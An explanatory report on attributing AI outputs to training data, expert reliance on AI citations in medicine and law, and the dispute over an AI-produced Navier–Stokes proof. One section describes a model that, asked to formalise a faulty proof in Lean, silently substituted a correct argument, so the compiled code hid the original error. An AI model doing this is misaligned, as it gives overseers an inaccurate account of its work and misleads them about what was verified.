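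In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and tried to trace the complete training run with MAGIC, a method that works backwards through every step. In a model with 86 million parameters, one quantity in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies the quantity by more than $10^{50}$, while the largest number a computer can store in a standard format is about $10^{38}$. Nearly half the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

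Capping the number stopped the overflow, but the estimates were still poor. Lee and colleagues removed sets of training passages, retrained the models and compared the changes with the method's predictions. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance. The method did much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, the typical correlations for four stretches of 100 steps were between 0.86 and 0.99.

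Even these good rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues retrained on the same passages with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of passages barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). There may therefore be no stable answer to which document a model learned something from. A page could be among the most important in one run and make no difference in the next because it came up at a different point in training.

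The effects of different kinds of text were more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts having the strongest effects in every run. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of this effect came from the layout rather than the arithmetic.

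A professional can use an answer about groups of training data. A hospital choosing a model would like to know whether forum posts as a group make the model's answers about doses more casual, and doesn't need to know which post affected one sentence. A developer could test this by training a smaller model without the forum posts. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) takes a similar approach to behaviour. It looks for the training data behind a general pattern in the model's internal activity, such as a harmful tendency, instead of behind a single answer. Simple versions of this method performed about as well as classical influence functions and were more than ten times faster.

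*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which trains a model slightly towards its own output and slightly away from it, then finds the training passages whose loss changes most. In a test that retrained a model from scratch on a collection of books, removing the 20 to 100 passages ranked highest by this method hurt the model's prediction of the output more than removing the passages chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. The test covered four outputs, and the collection had 2 million tokens, about one two-millionth of what OLMo-2-32B was trained on.

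### What a trace would require in practice

Suppose a medical publisher believes that a model's advice on a drug comes from the publisher's handbook and asks for proof. An investigator would first need the full training text, including text from later stages, such as the example conversations that teach a model to answer questions. An index like OLMoTrace's could then show within seconds whether the training text contains the handbook's phrases. A match would establish that the model could have learned from the handbook, which may be all the publisher needs for a claim about copying.

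Estimating influence also requires the model's weights. Methods that follow training step by step need saved checkpoints, the optimizer's settings, and a record of which text the model was trained on at each step. A developer that didn't keep these records can't recreate them without training the model again.

Applying these methods to a full training set also takes a great deal of computing or storage. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using only four high-end processors. Its speed test scored 512 training passages of 512 tokens each, while the training text of OLMo-2-32B would fill about 9 billion such passages. At the compression used in the paper, storing one passage's gradient for one layer takes about 8 kilobytes. Storing the gradients for all 9 billion passages would take roughly 74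 terabytes per layer, or nearly 30 petabytes for a model with 400 such layers, more than 700 times the disk space that OLMoTrace uses. Without the stored gradients, every new batch of questions would need another pass through the training text, which takes about as much computing as training on it.

A developer could reduce the computation by running BM25 or an embedding search first and calculating influence only for the documents it finds. This is sensible if the aim is to find documents that state the fact. But because the families of methods agree so little, the first search would probably miss many documents that a gradient method would rank highly.

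The last requirement is a test that both sides accept before they see the result. American courts ask for a reliable method under Rule 702, but no one can state an error rate for influence estimates on a large commercial model, because no one has retrained such a model often enough to measure it. The developer could plant invented facts in the training text, as Yu and colleagues did in their experiment, and report how often the chosen method finds them. Some facts would have to appear in more documents than others, or the test would overstate the method's accuracy. The result would give the publisher some idea of how much to trust the method, though it would not prove that the method is right about the drug handbook.

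### What developers disclose about training data

Most commercial developers don't meet even the first requirement. The system cards (public safety reports) for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both from 2025, describe the training data in a few sentences. They mention public web pages, data from other companies, material from users, and text that the developers or their contractors produced. A publisher can't tell from this whether the training data included its handbook.

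Developers have reasons for keeping the training text private. It may include licensed material they have no right to republish, competitors could copy the selection, and a complete list would help anyone who wants to sue. Liu and colleagues also note that a tool like OLMoTrace can expose personal information and copyrighted work in the training data. But a company could run such an index on its own servers and report only whether a given passage appears in the data. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training text, so the outputs of closed models can't be traced this way mainly because their developers have chosen not to allow it.

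Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, requires providers to name the main public datasets they used and say whether they licensed data or generated it with other models. For text collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies.

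The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should work reasonably well for large websites, such as a newspaper's, whose owners can check whether their domain is listed. A law firm's small newsletter will probably not be listed, even if a crawler collected its pages. The template also lets providers report the amount of text in very broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

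The summary is almost useless for tracing a particular output. It names domains and datasets but doesn't contain the documents, which are needed both to search for a phrase and to use influence methods. The compliance lawyer could learn that a model's developer had collected text from a large legal website, but not whether that text included the page with the wrong limit. If she needs to know that, her best option is to use a model whose training text she can search, such as OLMo, though it may write worse answers than the closed models.

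The template also includes a question about whether the provider trained on data from its own users. A researcher who has shared an unpublished argument with a chatbot can learn from the answer whether the company trains on users' conversations, but not whether it trained on hers.

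## Whether experts check the sources they are shown

Few professionals can trace a model's answer into its training data, but most can open the sources that come with the answer. In Peskoff and Stewart (2023), domain experts graded answers from language models and found them coherent but not consistently accurate. In ExpertQA, another early project, experts wrote questions and then judged both the answers and their sources. Experts in studies like these only have to look for mistakes, while at work they have to interrupt another task to check a source.

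### A claim next to its evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed display would make researchers more careful. Their interface splits a chatbot's answer about research papers into separate claims. It shows each claim next to the matching claim from a paper, with the passage that supports it, and lists relevant claims missing from the answer. They compared it with an interface that works like a commercial chatbot, where clicking a highlighted sentence brings up the source text.

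The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, most of whom used language models at least once a week. Each did two tasks, one with each interface. The tasks were based on four papers on Mars missions that they did not already know well. In one task they edited a 300-word draft comparing the papers, and in the other a draft defending one paper against possible criticism. A language model had written both drafts. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task.

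After using PaperTrail, participants trusted the model less. Their average rating was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 after the ordinary interface. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how much of the draft each person had left alone:

$$\text{Reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

Reliance here is the share of the model's words that a participant kept, ignoring common words such as "the". Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but their average reliance was 0.75, compared with 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that could easily be chance. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

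This measure is a poor guide to whether anyone caught a mistake. A researcher who checks every claim and finds the draft correct gets the same score, 1, as one who checks nothing. Correcting a single wrong number in those 200 words lowers the score only to 0.995. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to verify its accuracy. The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate change in editing.

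Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded the results of another 12 people who finished the study. Some of these people had spent less than ten minutes on each task and never used the interface's features. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing two interfaces, but it also removes some of the people who did not check the sources.

More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail probably added to the time pressure, since it took about 90 seconds to answer a new question and participants rated it less usable than the ordinary interface. Participants also had little at stake. One did not believe everything the model wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". A researcher defending her own paper would presumably take more care.

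### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical trials can measure mistakes directly because the cases have known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

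About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, three of which were unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also did not test whether sources or explanations would have helped.

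Experience only partly protects experts from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

An explanation might help a doctor notice that AI advice is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage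 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more than those who saw a single diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their other results do little to support this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When they looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6%. Those who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. Each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, so these rates are rough.

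Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. Participants got 72.5% right with the model's explanations and 48.5% with only its predictions. But when the model was wrong, they corrected its error less than half the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial with clinicians in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased AI advice.

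In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. Then they saw a RAG system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

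Doctors were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought the system's sources supported a wrong one. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the system's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These doctors had to rate every source, so they were probably more attentive than doctors in a clinic would be. Yet in nearly half of the 48 decisions, they accepted a source as support for a wrong answer. Either they misread the source or it really did support the answer, in which case reading more carefully would not have helped. Chanda and colleagues did not assign this support at random, doctors who were already in doubt may have read the sources more generously, and the numbers are small. Still, the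 pattern is a reason to doubt that looking at the references is enough for doctors to catch wrong answers.

### What citations do to trust

Citations can make an answer more convincing before anyone reads them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in the results, and it made no difference if the links were broken or invented.

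In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations. One citation raised trust, and five raised it no further. Some participants received random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. The abstract reports that trust rose even with these, although the detailed results show that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

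Each citation in that experiment appeared only as a number until the participant moved the mouse over it, so nobody could tell a random citation from a relevant one without checking. Participants checked the citations for only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they did check random citations, they sensibly trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations.

*Search Arena* (2025) studied people's votes between pairs of AI search answers. It estimated that irrelevant citations added almost as much to an answer's appeal as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively).

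Researchers seem less easily impressed by citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, they clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons by 102 researchers, who preferred answers with a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. The effects were only a few percentage points, and these researchers, too, had been asked to judge answers.

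Real sources do help some readers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. All the sources were genuine and relevant. The table shows how often people agreed with the wrong answers:

| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it |
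|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Sources alone reduced agreement by ten points, but most of that benefit disappeared when the answer also included an explanation, as chatbot answers usually do.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right more often than when they didn't open one (37.0% of the time compared with 24.2%). Some of this difference may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

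The participants in these experiments on clicking were members of the public who risked nothing by not checking. A lawyer who could face sanctions has more reason to check the sources but less time to do it.

### The cost of checking twelve citations

Suppose an answer saves the compliance lawyer 30 minutes and has 12 citations that each take four minutes to check. Checking all of them would take 48 minutes, so she would finish 18 minutes later than if she had worked without the model. She will probably check a few and hope the rest are similar.

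If exactly one of the 12 is bad and she picks $k$ of them at random, the chance that she misses it is:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{12 - k}{12}$$

| Citations checked | Minutes spent | Minutes still saved | Chance of missing the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 75% |
| 7 | 28 | 2 | 42% |
| 12 | 48 | −18 | 0% |

Seven checks take nearly all the time the model saved her, and she still has a 42% chance of missing the problem. Sampling works better when bad citations are common. If two of the 12 were bad, three checks would miss both 55% of the time. But a good product has few bad citations, so they are hard to find by sampling.

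The table also assumes that she recognizes a bad citation when she reads it. If she does so only half the time, she will find the bad one with three checks in one case out of eight.

In practice she would first check the claims that could do the most harm if they were wrong, such as a legal limit, and anything that surprised her. This should work better than random sampling, though it won't catch an error that sounds right to her, such as "never has to give more than four", which reads like an ordinary legal rule.

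She would break even at 2.5 minutes per citation, because 12 checks would then take exactly 30 minutes. If the answer included an exact quotation for each claim and she could check one in a minute, she could check them all and still save 18 minutes. There is some evidence that the effort of checking affects people's behavior. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research showing that users defer to a system more when its output is harder to confirm.

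If a wrong sentence in the manual could get the bank fined, she should either check every citation that matters, even if the model then saves her no time, or do the research herself.

### Better interfaces or more time

The break-even calculation favours better interfaces, and so does a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 doctors who had AI training, offered them optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating that three other language models had produced. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

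This suggests that directing attention to a doubtful answer works better than giving the reader more to inspect. But the doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers also chose the errors themselves, and other models may miss some of the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own because they make the same ones. A doctor who gets a green light on one of those mistakes might check even less.

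A critic of this approach would say that a professional without time to check sources is responsible in name only. Courts sanction lawyers who file invented citations even if they were too busy to check them, and the FDA's test is whether clinicians are able to review the basis of a recommendation, not whether they have time to. On this view, a better display mainly lets the employer or the software company blame the professional for not reading evidence that was on the screen.

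The PaperTrail participants' comments fit this argument, but they are the only direct evidence for it here. None of these experiments varied how much time people had. The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is not especially rushed, and the planted errors still misled them. To test the effect of time, someone would have to give randomly chosen professionals 10, 20 or 40 minutes for the same work and count the mistakes they catch. More time would probably help, but Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that professionals would miss some errors even if they looked carefully at the sources.

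The two views also conflict less than they seem to. The interface largely determines whether a check takes four minutes or one, and the employer decides whether the expert has time for it. If the bank counts all 30 minutes as saved and fills them with other work, the lawyer will fall behind if she checks the citations, even at one minute each.

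## A verified proof whose sources are disputed

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking that professionals in other fields have no time for. A mathematician or a language model writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the software rejects the proof if any step fails. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its AI agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced related results and publicly asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from his unpublished drafts.

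### What the agents proved

The equations are:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p = \nu\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ an outside force. The second equation keeps the volume of every piece of fluid constant. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow, one without jumps or kinks, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In versions A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In versions C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth force may act on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D in which the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but its speed grows without limit.

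Allowing a force makes the problem easier in one respect. Anyone can pick a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the first equation and let $f$ be whatever is left over:

$$f = \partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\Delta u$$

Normally the leftover $f$ becomes infinite too, so the agents had to find a flow whose terms grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep $f$ smooth.

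Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote part of the proof for human readers, and their version gives the sizes involved. The flow is a vortex around an axis. The width of its core is proportional to a length $\lambda$, which shrinks to zero at the moment of breakdown. The core's height is proportional to $\lambda^{1-\delta}$ and its speed to $\lambda^{-1-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a positive number below 1/200. Its energy is proportional to the speed squared times the volume:

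$$(\lambda^{-1-\delta})^2 \times \lambda^2 \times \lambda^{1-\delta} = \lambda^{1-3\delta}$$

The exponent is positive, so the core's energy falls to zero while its speed rises to infinity. The friction term grows like $\lambda^{-3-\delta}$. Once the core is 100 times narrower, that term is about a million times larger, and the other terms must cancel it almost exactly. Lei and Ren build a flow in which nearly all of the remainder lies in a shell around the axis. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) then adds rapidly oscillating pulses to remove it.

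### What the Lean check covers

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, produced the Lean version in 17 hours. The code compiled, according to Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and mathematicians agree that the theorem is correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people must still confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the problem they set out to solve. This takes much less reading than checking the proof, since it involves only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

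The check does not cover the 166-page paper that OpenAI released with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a model can turn a wrong argument into a right one when translating it into Lean. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who knew only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

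They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order $m$ using another function's derivatives up to order $m+4$, but the closest Lean theorem requires $m+5$. Both proofs add up infinitely many waves, and each extra derivative makes the high-frequency waves smaller by another power of the frequency. Four extra derivatives are enough to keep the sum finite, but the Lean code uses five, so its lemma is slightly weaker than the paper's. For an estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

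None of this puts the theorem in doubt, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can cite the theorem with confidence. If she needs one of the lemmas, she should check the paper's argument herself or use the Lean version.

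Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve for every program. So no method can always work, but someone can still compare one lemma with one Lean theorem, as they did here with some help from GPT-6 Astra.

### The published ideas behind the proof

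Lean records which earlier theorems each step uses, but not where the idea for the step came from. In this case, much of that information has been published. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing flows that break down under a force, while most of the field relied on computer simulations. Their method combines an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved flow, into one flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Each layer had a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not meet the Millennium conditions.

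Quanta reports that both OpenAI and Buckmaster's team relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, regards Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

It is less clear how much of their technique remains in OpenAI's proof. Scientific American credits them with the approach of using a force. But the proof that Lei and Ren describe centres on a single shrinking vortex, which does not obviously resemble an infinite sequence of layers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company's approach and that of Buckmaster's team "appear to be different". Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this. All the papers are public, so specialists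 can compare them to work this out.

Part II gives some credit in its reference list, which includes Martínez-Zoroa's 2024 paper on a breakdown in a porous medium and an older paper on the Navier–Stokes equations that Buckmaster wrote with Vlad Vicol. The second paper matters for the dispute over the drafts because a model could have learned some of Buckmaster's ideas from work he had already published.

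### What each side says about the drafts

Buckmaster worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, though both describe the work as personal and not their employers' project. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant, and put all their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes both sides and says the pair collaborated for almost a year. They made their breakthrough on August 15, and a week later they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

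| Subject | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of OpenAI's work | The first prompt came after information about the pair's work had reached OpenAI | Work began on September 1, after rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems |
| First contact | He emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3 | OpenAI reached out after it finished the Lean check on September 6 |
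| Prompts | OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, which proved untrue | Staff gave separate groups of agents all four versions of the problem, then passed useful results between groups |
| Drafts | OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training | Neither staff nor agents saw the pair's work before its release |

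In both accounts, OpenAI started after news of the pair's work had begun to spread, although OpenAI says it realized only later who the rumour was about. OpenAI's own description also supports Buckmaster's point about the prompts. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once, and staff intervened repeatedly. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem without a force, which took about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to combine the best ideas from different groups. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them had started. NPR estimates that it cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

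Buckmaster argues that a model would not arrive at the forced route within days from the problem statement alone, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. His suspicion is understandable, but the choice of route is weak evidence of a leak, because versions C and D of the problem explicitly allow a force and OpenAI assigned them their own agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

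The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI suggested he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, denies asking for Alpöge's name to be removed, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that would recognize the pair's priority.

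OpenAI's position on user data became firmer within two days. Its September 8 announcement said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified" data (data without names and other identifying details) from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The following evening, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes this statement.

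The denial goes back two months from that statement, to about July 9. It therefore covers the August breakthrough, the part of the work most worth copying, but not most of the year the pair had worked. Buckmaster says progress was slow during that earlier period, as they studied earlier papers and improved on preliminary results, but even slow progress could have revealed to a model which route they had chosen and which attempts had failed. The statement also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true if the possibility it could not rule out concerns the older data.

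Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone. Later that month he told NPR there was a great deal of circumstantial evidence that "they" had known more about the pair's work than they admitted. He said "they" could mean the agents.

### Evidence that would answer the question

Zeynep Tufekci, whose New York Times column is excerpted in The Week's *Proof*, doubts that OpenAI could tell whether its model had used the drafts, but the company could find out a good deal. It should know which user conversations went into training the internal model and any other model it used in the project. Removing the names from a draft leaves the mathematics in place, so a search of the training text for unusual phrases and formulas would still find it. If the search covered all of that text and found nothing, direct training on the drafts would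 be very unlikely, although the search might miss a reworded version. As with the medical publisher's handbook, a match would show only that the model could have learned from the drafts.

The project's logs might be more revealing. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and these should show when one of them first proposed each important step and what it had just read. The logs would also contain the instructions from staff, which matter because someone who had heard about the pair's work could have steered the agents towards a force without any drafts entering the model. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts, but the prompts alone would not show what was in the training data.

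Buckmaster has the drafts, presumably with dates, and can compare them with OpenAI's public proof without OpenAI's help. Shared ideas would be weak evidence that the proof drew on the drafts, because both could come from the same published papers. Better evidence would be an arbitrary detail that appears in both but nowhere else in print, such as a peculiar constant, an odd choice of notation or a mistake. A lack of such details would not clear OpenAI completely, since a model can learn a strategy without copying its wording.

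A biologist has made a similar complaint about Anthropic. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

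Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. This denial is broader than OpenAI's because it has no two-month limit. But it doesn't address Mestre's explanation, since a person can guide a search without seeing a transcript. Two teams that search the same databases may also find the same system independently. Unlike the mathematicians, the biologists had no equivalent of Lean to check the result. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

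### A proof that taught mathematicians little

Most mathematicians who tried to read OpenAI's paper in September complained instead that it was hard to understand. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. In CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared reading it to skipping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written, but he also described the Euler paper that he and Alpöge had rushed out as "AI slop".

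On September 11, Tao, Maynard and 23 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, which *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces in full. They argue that solving famous problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies treat it as a benchmark. A solution used to be a sign that someone had found a new idea, which others would then simplify and teach until it reached the textbooks. They write that when a company rushes out its result, nobody has time to isolate the new methods or cite the work they came from, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

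More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies that mathematicians already have proofs too large for one person to absorb. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages written over decades. A whole community may have to interpret an AI's proof in the same way.

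Later work supports both sides. Lei and Ren, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, finished the first part of their readable version before the end of September. They introduced a simpler model of the vortex's core that makes the construction easier to follow. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026), from the same month, shows that a class of flows with the main features of OpenAI's vortex cannot break down if the force is analytic. This condition is stricter than smoothness and means that a power series reproduces the force near every point. A force of zero is analytic, so a flow of this class could not break down without a force either. Mathematicians can learn something from this result about where the proof's method stops working, which they cannot learn from a Lean certificate.

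But this understanding took a lot of human work after the announcement. Part I alone is longer than OpenAI's whole paper, and Lei and Ren say that they claim no original mathematical contribution. Universities mostly reward new theorems, so the medallists have reason to worry about who will do this work if companies keep producing proofs faster than people can explain them.

OpenAI responded on September 21 by setting up a mathematics advisory group to help review and share new results. One member is Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration. The group has no say over how fast the company pursues new results. A month later OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically sound. This time it held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The delay gives the committee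 time to prepare an explanation, but other mathematicians can't check the proof or look for their own ideas in it until the committee releases it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is much harder to read. Alpöge found it with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days. Lean specialists have certified the proof, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians are divided over the value of a proof that no person has read in full. A 76,000-line version followed five days after the first. Reading it at the same speed would take under three days, though the reader probably wouldn't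 understand much of it.

A number theorist may not need to understand either version. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those are now proved whether or not anyone can explain the proof. She would need an explanation to adapt the method to another problem or to find out whose earlier ideas it used.

### Stating what nobody could attribute

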